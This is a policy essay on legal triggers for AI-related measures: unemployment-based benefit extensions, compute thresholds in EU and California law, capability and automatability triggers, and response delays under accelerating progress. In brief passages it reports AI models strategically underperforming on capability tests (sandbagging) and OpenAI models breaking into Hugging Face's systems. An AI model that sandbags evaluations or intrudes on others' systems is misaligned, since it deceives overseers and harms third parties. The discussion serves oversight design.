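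A draft federal bill would use layoff notices instead. Employers with 100 or more workers already have to give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, the bill would also require them to disclose whether AI was a "substantial factor," describe the AI involved and give a good-faith estimate of the share of job losses due to AI. These notices could provide earlier information because they come before the layoffs, but they would miss small employers and companies that shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled.

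Employers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role in layoffs. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. If blaming AI also gets its workers longer benefits at public expense, the company can make the layoffs less painful at no cost to itself. A company that expects bad publicity or a tax is likely to blame the economy instead. Casar's bill would give some companies a reason to understate AI's role. According to the Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. The company could avoid the tax by claiming that it used the model to improve its service.

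Penalties for false reports would help only against clear lies. In the call center example, managers could honestly report either 68 or 55 percent, and would probably choose the figure that suited them.

Surveys are less vulnerable because no company's tax or benefit depends on its own answer. Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper want to add questions to federal surveys about how workplaces use AI and which occupations it affects most (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). Statisticians could then compare occupations. If employment fell by 3 percent in jobs that use AI heavily and rose by 1 percent in otherwise similar jobs, the gap of 4 percentage points would be a rough estimate of AI's effect. The estimate would depend on which jobs they considered similar, so it would be better for judging how serious the problem is than for triggering benefits at an exact threshold.

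Warner has also proposed that participating employers send the government combined and anonymized data on their workforces. The bill would give officials 180 days after it passes to set up a reporting process (Office of Sen. Warner, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section*, 2026). If participation is voluntary, companies with embarrassing figures could stay out, which would make the data unsuitable for a trigger.

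### The warning from Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has already tried to tie benefits to the cause of a layoff. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for people who lost their jobs because of imports. It offered income support and retraining, but workers had to petition the Department of Labor, whose investigators decided whether imports had contributed enough to the layoffs. The original test was so strict that no workers qualified until 1969.

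Congress loosened the eligibility test for Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1974, but investigators still had to separate job losses caused by foreign competition from those caused by weak demand or automation. Laid-off factory workers could get very different help depending on whether their employer had lost sales to imports or to a domestic rival with better machines. Since July 2022, when part of the program's legal authority lapsed, the Labor Department has been unable to approve petitions from new groups of workers.

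The retraining itself may have worked. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with similar workers whose petitions went to strict ones, and found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years. His study also suggests that a worker's access to retraining depended partly on which investigator handled the case.

Investigators would have an even harder job with AI. Customs records show how many shoes are imported, but no comparable record shows how much work an AI system does in place of employees. A program like Transition Wages would be easier to run if it accepted anyone who had lost a long-held job and wanted to retrain. It would cost more and include people whom AI had not affected, but the government would not have to investigate each layoff.

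### Harms that unemployment misses

Blake reports that AI has caused no major displacement of workers so far, and that the job cuts companies attribute to it have mostly been in technology. Experts told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that the biggest change may be in the tasks people do at work rather than mass unemployment. But Hawley has warned of unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within five years, and cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

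Even if the pessimists are right, the unemployment rate may understate the damage, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

Suppose a town has 1,600 adults, of whom 960 have jobs and 40 are looking for one. AI then eliminates 60 jobs. If everyone who loses a job keeps looking, unemployment rises from 4 to 10 percent. If half of them stop looking, 70 people are unemployed in a labor force of 970, and the rate is 7.2 percent. Wyden's top step at 8.5 percent would then not take effect, even though the town lost the same 60 jobs. Casar's use of U-4, which includes discouraged workers, partly corrects for this. If 10 of the 30 who stopped looking counted as discouraged, U-4 would be 80 / 980, or 8.2 percent.

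The share of adults with a job would fall from 60 to about 56 percent in both cases, so it would be a better indicator of this kind of loss. But it also falls as a population ages and more people retire. Drafters could avoid that by counting only people aged 25 to 54, but this would leave out the youngest workers.

Young people may be among the first to suffer if companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing experienced staff. Suppose workers under 25 are 13 percent of the labor force, and their unemployment rate rises by 3.5 points because employers have stopped hiring graduates. That adds less than half a point to the national rate, so even Wyden's early trigger from 2025 would not fire. Graduates who stay in school because they can't find work would not count as unemployed. A separate trigger for young workers could detect the problem sooner, but its data would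 come from a smaller sample and be noisier.

Employment figures also don't capture cuts in pay. A translator whose rates fall by half because clients now use AI for first drafts still counts as employed. Casar's bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study such effects, including lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary work. The findings would not change the tax rate, though a later Congress could use them to write a better trigger.

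### The critics and their answers

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, says that governments could waste money preparing for job losses that never come, or leave workers without support if they do. GovAI recommends better measurement, stronger unemployment insurance and policies that can grow with AI's effect on jobs. A trigger can make a policy grow in roughly this way, but someone has to choose the numbers that set it off.

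The weakness of OpenAI's proposal is that it endorses automatic help without saying what level of unemployment should trigger it. Starting at 5 percent is a very different commitment from starting at 15 percent. It may be reasonable to leave the figure open until the data improve, but the legislature would still have to agree on it, possibly in the middle of a crisis, which is the delay a trigger is supposed to avoid.

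A new tax raises the stronger objection that it is premature. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports Casar's bill, answers that the tax will raise little revenue if the forecasts of mass job losses are wrong. This is only partly true, because the tax starts at 2 or 3 percent even when unemployment is low. If AI companies earned $500 billion by making workers more productive, without replacing any of them, the government would still collect $15 billion a year. A rate of zero below the threshold would match Booth's argument better, but then the fund would be empty when unemployment began to rise.

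Some people in the industry accept the idea of a tax. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Amodei has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from using AI models, and that the founder of DuckDuckGo, a search company, said the company would pay 10 percent on its tokens. Their support weakens the claim that a small tax would cripple AI companies, though it doesn't show that the tax is needed now.

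The most serious doubt about the benefit proposals is whether temporary aid can help with a lasting change. Unemployment insurance works best when a worker's old job, or one like it, will come back. Michael Ryan, a finance expert whom Blake interviewed, gives the example of someone whose skills are suddenly worth much less after 20 years in a career. A few months of checks won't necessarily solve that. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, likewise argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies.

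Suppose a worker who earned $1,500 a week can now find only a job that pays $900. The loss is $31,200 a year, and it could continue until retirement. At the current average, 52 weeks of benefits would total $24,700, and the payments would end when the worker took the lower-paid job.

Wyden replies that his bill is a needed first step, not a complete answer. Ryan likes the retraining payments because rebuilding a career is a different problem from finding another job. The payments could keep someone from taking a much worse job out of desperation, but only if there are better jobs to train for. If AI learned new occupations faster than people could, more weeks of training would not be enough, and lasting support such as Sanders's dividends would be more useful.

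## Could measured AI capabilities trigger legal duties?

Labor statistics can show AI's effects only after it has displaced workers, so a trigger that measures AI systems themselves could act earlier. The European Union, California and New York already have laws with such triggers. All three rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computation used to train a model.

### Compute thresholds already in law

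The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk," such as testing the models for dangerous behavior and reporting serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of July 2026, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a computer chip performs.

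The presumption applies automatically, without an official having to decide first. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the classification stands if the Commission rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

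These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and its duties are now in effect, according to the National Law Review. The table compares the two laws.

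| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Other condition | None | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties |
| What follows | Notice to the Commission, safety testing, incident reports | Transparency reports, plus a published safety framework from large developers |
| Who can change the threshold | European Commission | State legislature |
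| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

A company with €10 billion in revenue could therefore owe €300 million in Europe. California's maximum penalty, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, would be a minor expense for the same company.

The revenue condition in SB 53 goes against expert advice the governor had requested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cautioned against thresholds based on a company's general size, because small organizations such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build hugely influential models. The legislature conceded in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law. The condition also responds slowly because it uses the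 previous calendar year's revenue. A company whose revenue grows from $100 million to $2 billion in a year avoids the strictest duties until the following year.

New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

### Counting the operations

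The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the model's size and the amount of data:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token of text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process it and four more to learn from it. A model with 300 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 2.7 × 10^25, operations.

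The second method uses the hardware:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

If the developer ran 20,000 chips for 40 days, and each achieved 40 percent of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the total is about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. Both methods put the model well above the EU's threshold and at roughly a quarter of California's.

The developer makes the estimate, and the guidelines allow an error of 30 percent. A company that reports 0.8 × 10^25 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Outsiders can check the figure only if they can monitor the data center. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them, as happened with an earlier New York law on AI.

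### Why compute drifts away from capability

Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10^25 operations in 2023 would need about 3.3 × 10^24 in 2024 and 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026. The 2026 model would fall below the EU's threshold by a factor of 27, despite being as capable as the models the threshold was meant to cover.

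Meanwhile, computation becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford to train models that cross the threshold but are far from the most advanced. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. A fixed compute threshold can therefore produce both more false triggers and more missed ones. Raising it would exempt the ordinary models but miss even more of the efficient ones.

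Distillation widens the gap. A developer trains a large model, then uses its output to train a small one that can do many of the same things. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's total does not include the computation used to train the large one. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens of text, which takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.2 × 10^23. Together, these bring the small model's total to about a fifth of the EU's threshold, even if training the large one took 10^26.

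The developer could lower the total further, to just the 1.2 × 10^23 operations, by publishing the text. The guidelines exclude compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. New York's legislature anticipated part of this problem. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a very large one, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

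Developers can also apply more computation when a model is used rather than when it is trained. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a thousand tokens. If it reasons for a million tokens before answering, it needs 2 × 10^17 and may solve much harder problems, but its training compute is the same.

Some ways of staying under the compute thresholds don't work. The EU counts every operation equally, so a developer can't lower its count by using less precise arithmetic. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a developer stops the original run at 0.9 × 10^26 operations and adds 0.2 × 10^26 of later training, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds California's threshold of 10^26.

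Training compute still has an advantage over capability, because a developer can calculate it before training begins and prepare to comply. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute may work best as an easy first filter for models that deserve a closer look. If crossing the threshold leads only to a test, a false trigger does little harm, which supports leaving the EU's threshold low and making the first duties light.

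### Updating the threshold

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, but only "when necessary," so the Commission decides when the duty applies. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one by April 2026. The threshold was still 10^25 in July.

California's technology department reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes. The law applies automatically to new models, but keeping its definitions current requires a vote of the legislature.

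Bommasani and colleagues argue that a law should also let officials replace the indicator, because changing the threshold won't help if computation no longer predicts what a model can do. The EU's law partly allows this. When the Commission designates a model individually, it can consider test results, the size of the training data or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also alert it to a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

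### Laws that wait for a capability

A capability threshold avoids drift because it is based on what an AI system can do. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes that legislators pass contingent laws now for many possible futures. Some rules would tighten gradually as models improve, and others would take effect at a fixed point. For example, once AI reached a chosen benchmark, the law could ban developers from training it on information about human weaknesses, such as herd behavior, that might help it manipulate people.

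Skladany argues that companies would benefit from knowing in advance how the law will respond to new capabilities. He also says that legislators could amend the rules at any time, but frequent amendments would make the law less predictable. He does not choose the benchmark or the score, which are the hardest parts to agree on.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit AI systems based on their capabilities. It would cover superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Congress has not passed it. Targeting precursors makes sense if a ban would come too late once a superintelligent system existed. But useful systems can have the same traits, and Reason objected that the bill would criminalize today's AI.

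Such a definition also needs a test and a pass mark. Suppose a law listed the ability to break into a secure computer network without human help. If a model succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts, lawyers could disagree about whether it has the ability. The answer may also change if the model has better tools or more time.

### Companies' own triggers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made if-then commitments, in which a company promises a particular safeguard if its model shows a particular capability. For instance, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make it very hard for customers to get that help. Skladany considers these promises inadequate because they do not cover every company, carry no penalties and let private firms decide how much safety is enough.

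A company can also change its own policy. Anthropic's early safety policy included commitments to pause in some circumstances. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a 2026 rewrite replaced these with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Companies may have good reasons for such changes, since they wrote their first thresholds before they had much experience with the tests. But a promise to pause has the weakness that Kydland and Prescott described. It is easy to make when the danger is distant, but hard to keep when a rival is about to release a better product.

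SB 53 makes such policies more binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they must publish any changes, with reasons, within 30 days. But the law sets no particular standards, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the analysis describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company can therefore openly weaken a commitment before it becomes inconvenient. If the same commitment were written into law, the company would first have to persuade lawmakers to change it.

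### Rules that start when AI can do the compliance work

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose a trigger based on a helpful capability. Under their "automatability trigger," a safety rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. O'Keefe and Frazier generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, and they intend the proposal to appeal to both. Companies would avoid expensive rules today, and people worried about the risks would have a law ready for later.

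Their example is a rule against exporting certain AI models without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million to train and make it much easier for a person without advanced biology training to engineer a pathogen. Human experts now do much of the testing for this, which a small company might not be able to afford. The rule would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test met four conditions:

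- It can determine whether the rule covers a model.
- It wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of harmless models and misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones.
- Every company can buy it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

A company with 20 models would pay at most $200,000 for testing. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that compute thresholds ensure that the companies paying such costs are rich, but don't limit the costs themselves.

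Even low error rates can produce many false alarms when few models are dangerous. If 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the test will catch about 10 of them, but it will also flag about 10 of the 990 harmless ones. About half of the flagged models will be harmless, so the human check is essential.

The main risk, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that the dangerous capability arrives before the tool that tests for it. For example, AI may learn to use knowledge of pathogens before it learns to detect that knowledge in a model. They expect the law to encourage companies to build the tool, because the tool would have a ready market. But the companies best able to build it may be the ones that the rule would restrict, and they could postpone the rule by not building it. Legislators could set a date by which the rule takes effect even without the tool, though some companies might then have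 to comply at a high cost.

The trigger is also unsuitable for some rules. If a law requires a company to wait six months before releasing a model, better AI will not shorten the wait.

### Requirements that tighten when progress speeds up

Bank regulators can require banks to hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. Mehta adapts this idea to AI models that companies use internally. He starts with a measure of how much damage a model could do:

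Effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and the most widely connected systems so far. If a model has 10^26 operations of effective training compute, an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1, multiplying the three gives 8 × 10^24. If the company connects the model to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the result becomes 4 × 10^25. The company would then need stronger safeguards, such as independent audits or tighter limits on what the model can access, even though the model is the same.

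A second measure, the Capability Surge Index, tracks how quickly these results are rising across the leading companies, along with scores on dangerous-capability tests and long tasks. When the index rises quickly, requirements would tighten for everyone. Mehta suggests measuring the change over weeks or a few quarters, since AI develops faster than credit booms. A single dangerous test result could also trigger tighter rules immediately.

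Moving requirements are harder to game than a fixed threshold, because a company can't be sure where the threshold will be when it finishes a model. Mehta also thinks that rules that relax in quiet periods are more likely to survive changes of government. But a rule that responds to the speed of progress can relax when AI is at its most dangerous. If an index of capability rises by 10 points one year, 20 the next and 5 in the third, the rule loosens in the third year, when AI is more capable than ever. Similarly, the look-back test for Extended Benefits can end help while unemployment is still high. Mehta's basic safeguards would stay in place, which limits the problem.

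Another difficulty is that the autonomy scores are relative. If every company's systems became twice as autonomous at the same time, their scores would not change, so the surge index could miss part of the kind of industry-wide jump it is supposed to detect.

Companies would also have an incentive to choose favorable scores, as banks have done when calculating their own risks. Bank regulators responded by setting a minimum. If a bank's own method gives $50 billion of risk-weighted assets and the standard method gives $100 billion, the bank must use at least $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables for AI and would make companies publish both their own results and the standard ones.

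He acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. Auditors cannot check an AI model's capabilities on a balance sheet, and no central bank can rescue the system if a dangerous model spreads. The safeguards would rest on uncertain estimates of uncertain quantities, which could give false confidence.

### What could serve as an indicator?

A legislature that wanted a single measure of general progress would have three main candidates.

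| Indicator | Who measures it | When it stops being informative | How a score could be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | METR, a nonprofit research group | When models finish the longest tasks in the test | A model fails on purpose, or its developer withholds good tools |
| Combined index of benchmarks | Research groups such as Epoch AI | Later than any single benchmark, if researchers keep adding harder ones | A model underperforms on several tests |
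| Share of AI research done by AI | AI companies | Near 100 percent, when it matters most | A company chooses a narrow definition |

METR measures how long skilled people take to finish a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, models would go from 8-hour to 32-hour tasks in 14 months. If the estimated task length is off by a factor of two, a legal trigger based on it could fire about seven months early or late.

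Longer tasks are also expensive to create. At $100 an hour, timing one person on each of 50 tasks that take 160 hours would cost $800,000. A government could easily afford that, but the work takes at least a month, and models may improve in the meantime.

A combined index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. Researchers can then compare models tested on different benchmarks, and replace an easy benchmark without restarting the index. But the index's units have no natural meaning, so legislators would have to decide what a given score, such as 200, should trigger. A single score could also hide a danger, such as a model that is mediocre at most subjects but excellent at designing viruses. And because the research group that produces the index can revise its method, the law would have to specify which version counts, or risk a dispute like the one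 over Argentina's GDP.

The share of AI research done by AI is the measure closest to what people worried about an intelligence explosion want to know, but it is also the hardest to define. Suppose a project takes people 60 hours of programming and 40 hours of choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI takes over 90 percent of the programming, a company could report that AI does 90 percent of the programming or 54 percent of the research.

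The percentage also changes least when the effects are largest. If AI does 90 percent of a 100-hour project almost instantly, people need 10 hours to finish it. If AI does 99 percent, they need one hour, so research is ten times faster although the indicator has risen by only 9 points. A law could instead be based on how long companies take to make a given improvement, though only they have the data.

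### Low scores on purpose

Goodhart's law is a particular problem for capability tests because both the developer and the model can affect the result. A company that wants to stay below a threshold could test an early version, give the model poor instructions or train it to refuse certain questions. Mehta cites evidence that advanced models can recognize some tests and strategically underperform on them, which researchers call sandbagging.

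Evaluators are more likely to uncover a model's hidden abilities if they can train it further themselves. If a little training raises its score from 20 to 80 percent, it probably had most of the ability already. Mehta therefore gives more credit for testing with better access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts as one hour, while an hour of asking questions from outside counts as 0.2. The weights are illustrative, but they would discourage a company from offering many hours of superficial testing.

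Compute records provide a useful check on test scores, since poor answers can't conceal how much computation went into a model. If a very large model scores much worse than smaller ones, regulators should test it more thoroughly before they accept the result.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public tests usually cover models that the public can use, but companies often use their most capable models internally first. Suppose a company's best internal model is six months ahead of the best public one, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months. If the public model can complete 16-hour tasks, the internal one can complete tasks of about 29 hours. A trigger set at 24 hours and based on public tests would not have fired, even though the internal model had already passed that threshold.

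Internal use can cause harm too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) reports that a model OpenAI used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

Mehta believes that tools a company never intends to sell are largely outside formal regulation. Andrš argues that the EU's AI Act may still apply to models that a company never releases publicly. Whether the law covers unreleased models matters most if AI systems begin to design their successors, because much of that work could happen before any release. In California, the duty to publish a transparency report begins when a developer deploys a model. But large developers must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use.

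The most direct remedy would be to apply the trigger when a company first uses a model internally, and to give independent evaluators access then. Regulators would still have to know the model exists. Computing records could reveal a large training run, and legal protection for whistleblowers, which Bommasani and colleagues discuss, could help employees report a test result their employer had concealed.

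### Should an official certify the result?

O'Keefe and Frazier would leave the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, and MacAskill's proposed pause depends on a panel of experts. Human judgment is valuable because no fixed test can anticipate every way a model might become dangerous. An official could notice that a model performed badly on a test but well for customers, or that it had broken into another company's computers. The official could also refuse to act on a high score if the test answers had leaked into the model's training data.

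However, certification brings back the delay that a trigger is supposed to remove. An official may hesitate to restrict a profitable industry on uncertain evidence, and may not have enough staff to gather better evidence. The European Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each evaluation took four people three months, the whole unit, doing nothing else, could complete 36 a year. In the United States, a president who wanted to prevent certification could dismiss the Secretary of Commerce.

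An official could also be too aggressive. Mehta warns that a government might use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities or punish companies that had fallen out of favor. He proposes legal limits on how officials use the data, court review and a requirement that the legislature periodically renew their powers. He would also have officials respond publicly to the surge index but leave the final decision to them, which bank regulators call guided discretion.

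If the official does nothing, the rule would never start under O'Keefe and Frazier's clause, whereas under the EU's presumption the duties apply unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The EU's approach is better for testing and reporting, since officials can lift those duties later. The case for requiring an official to confirm the result first is stronger for a ban or a long pause.

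## Could a trigger act in time if AI progress accelerated sharply?

Certification is one of five steps between a change in the world and a government's response to it. A trigger's total delay is their sum:

Total delay = reflection + publication + confirmation + certification + delivery

Reflection is the time before the change shows up in the indicator. Publication is the wait for the figure to be released, and confirmation is the extra time needed for an averaging window or a repeated test. After an official certifies the result, an agency or a company still has to deliver the measure, for example by paying benefits or adding safeguards. The sum excludes the legislative lag because the trigger removes it.

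Suppose a developer builds an AI system that can do many office jobs. The table estimates how many weeks would pass before a trigger based on unemployment extended the duration of benefits, and before a trigger based on AI capability restricted the system.

| Step | Unemployment trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 52 (companies adopt the system, then cut jobs) | 4 (the developer tests it) |
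| Publication | 3 | 1 |
| Confirmation | 9 (three-month average) | 4 (second round of tests) |
| Certification | 2 | 4 (outside review) |
| Delivery | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 71 weeks | 15 weeks |

The United States asks households about their work during one week near the middle of each month and publishes the unemployment rate about three weeks later. A three-month average then needs two more months of data to fully reflect a sudden jump. Michigan's extension in 2020 began 15 days after the week that triggered it, and states took about five weeks that spring to start paying a new benefit. The 52 weeks for adoption and layoffs are a guess, and they make up most of the total, so a different guess would change the answer more than any reform of the statistics would.

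The four weeks for outside review are based on METR's (2026) assessment of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The report was dated February 11, 2026, and METR published its assessment on March 12. A review of another Anthropic report from that February, on automated AI research, was not finished until May 8, at least about ten weeks later. At that speed, the capability trigger would take 21 weeks in total. In this second, more critical review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. A trigger that relied on the company's own judgment would be faster but less reliable. Neither review was a legal certification, and a statute could set a deadline for one.

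### How far AI could advance during the delay

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its combined index of AI benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise by about 4 points during the capability trigger's delay and 19 during the unemployment trigger's. Nineteen points is the difference between the scores of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and its GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026.

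METR (2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, if the best model can complete 16-hour tasks when the delay begins, its successors will complete tasks of about 28 hours after 15 weeks and about 220 hours, or more than five working weeks, after 71 weeks.

An indicator can also fail to reflect progress at all if AI capabilities exceed the range it can measure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR estimated the task length of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, at 16 hours or more, and could hardly measure anything longer with the tasks it had. A law with a 24-hour threshold could not have taken effect until METR had built longer tasks, however capable the model was.

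Progress is also uneven. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a gain of about 8 points in the two months before Mythos Preview, based on a reading of a graph of Anthropic's own estimates. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. The whole gain would fit within the capability trigger's delay. A trigger based on acceleration would also have had trouble, because the estimated growth rate is either 29 or 67 points a year, depending on which earlier model marks the start of the new trend.

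One jump doesn't establish a lasting acceleration. IFP, a think tank in Washington, noted that Epoch AI's index showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

Forecasters disagree about how much faster AI progress could become. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make six years of progress in two. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts in forecasting AI and 8 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong record on many kinds of question.

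*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers a more extreme scenario, in which AI does all the work of AI research. Better AI adds more research labor, but each further advance is harder to find. Estimates from three subfields suggest that the added labor would outweigh the growing difficulty. If so, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, and what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

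The table converts each trigger's delay into years of progress at today's pace.

| Pace of AI progress | During 15 weeks | During 71 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.3 years | 1.4 years |
| Three times faster | 0.9 years | 4.1 years |
| Ten times faster | 2.9 years | 13.7 years |

The capability trigger could still be useful in the extreme scenario if it fired early. If it fired when full automation began, it would take effect about a fifth of the way through the year and a half (78 weeks) of acceleration. The unemployment trigger would take effect near the end, unless companies adopted the new systems much faster than the table assumes.

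The acceleration might also be slower. Chan and colleagues point out that research needs computing power for experiments and the largest training runs can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that this cycle time is crucial. If each generation of AI takes three months to build the next, only four generations fit into a year, however large the improvements are. But if each takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to six months (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ...), and the model allows unlimited generations in that time. A capability trigger that fired after the first generation would take effect about two weeks too late.

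Ord expects something to stop the real process before it reaches such a point. His result still matters for designing a trigger, because a 15-week delay is tolerable if AI improves every three months but not if it improves every week. Speed limits or enforced pauses, which he lists among possible restrictions, would give slow institutions more time by lengthening the cycle.

Institutions with fixed schedules become slower relative to technology when it speeds up, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. If progress were ten times faster, as much would change in those 15 days as changes in 150 days now.

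### Economic indicators move last

A company has to learn what a new AI system can do, connect the system to its software and reorganize work before it can manage with fewer employees. Even then, it may stop hiring before dismissing anyone. Unemployment therefore rises only after AI has become capable and companies have adopted it.

Some economic indicators may even move the wrong way at first. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points to electricity and information technology, which lowered measured productivity while companies were paying to reorganize, then raised it sharply. A trigger that waited for productivity to rise could therefore act late even if many companies had already committed to AI.

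The earliest evidence is inside the AI companies. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Internal research data, which outsiders have the least access to, will probably move first, followed by tests of released models, surveys of business adoption, job vacancies and finally unemployment.

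This order is a reason to use different indicators for different policies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, recommends that security measures respond to demonstrated capabilities and that economic measures respond to observed effects such as job displacement and lower wages. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it, but paying benefits before anyone has lost a job would achieve little.

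The economic half of this advice assumes that disruption takes years, leaving time to observe it and react, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that if AI automated much office work at once, workers might not find comparable jobs in time, and retraining might not be enough. They also say that governments must build programs for displaced workers beforehand, since building them takes years of legislative and administrative work.

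One paper concludes that indicators are better for structuring regular assessments than for committing governments to an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached the top scores on tests meant to last for years, and policy did not change much in response to any single milestone. But no law had tied a response to those milestones, so the lack of action doesn't show that a legal trigger would have failed. It may mean that passing a test has little practical importance, which is a good argument against attaching severe measures to one.

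They suggest reconsidering policy once, for example, AI does more than 50 percent of AI research. If Anthropic's 26 percent figure is comparable and keeps rising by 5 points a month, it will pass 50 percent in early 2027.

### How much certainty should a trigger require?

Waiting for better evidence reduces false triggers but lengthens the delay. The right balance depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the problem is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false trigger. Waiting has an expected cost of p × C_missed, where C_missed is the harm that the measure would have prevented. Acting is therefore better when:

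p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

The table applies the formula to three invented measures.

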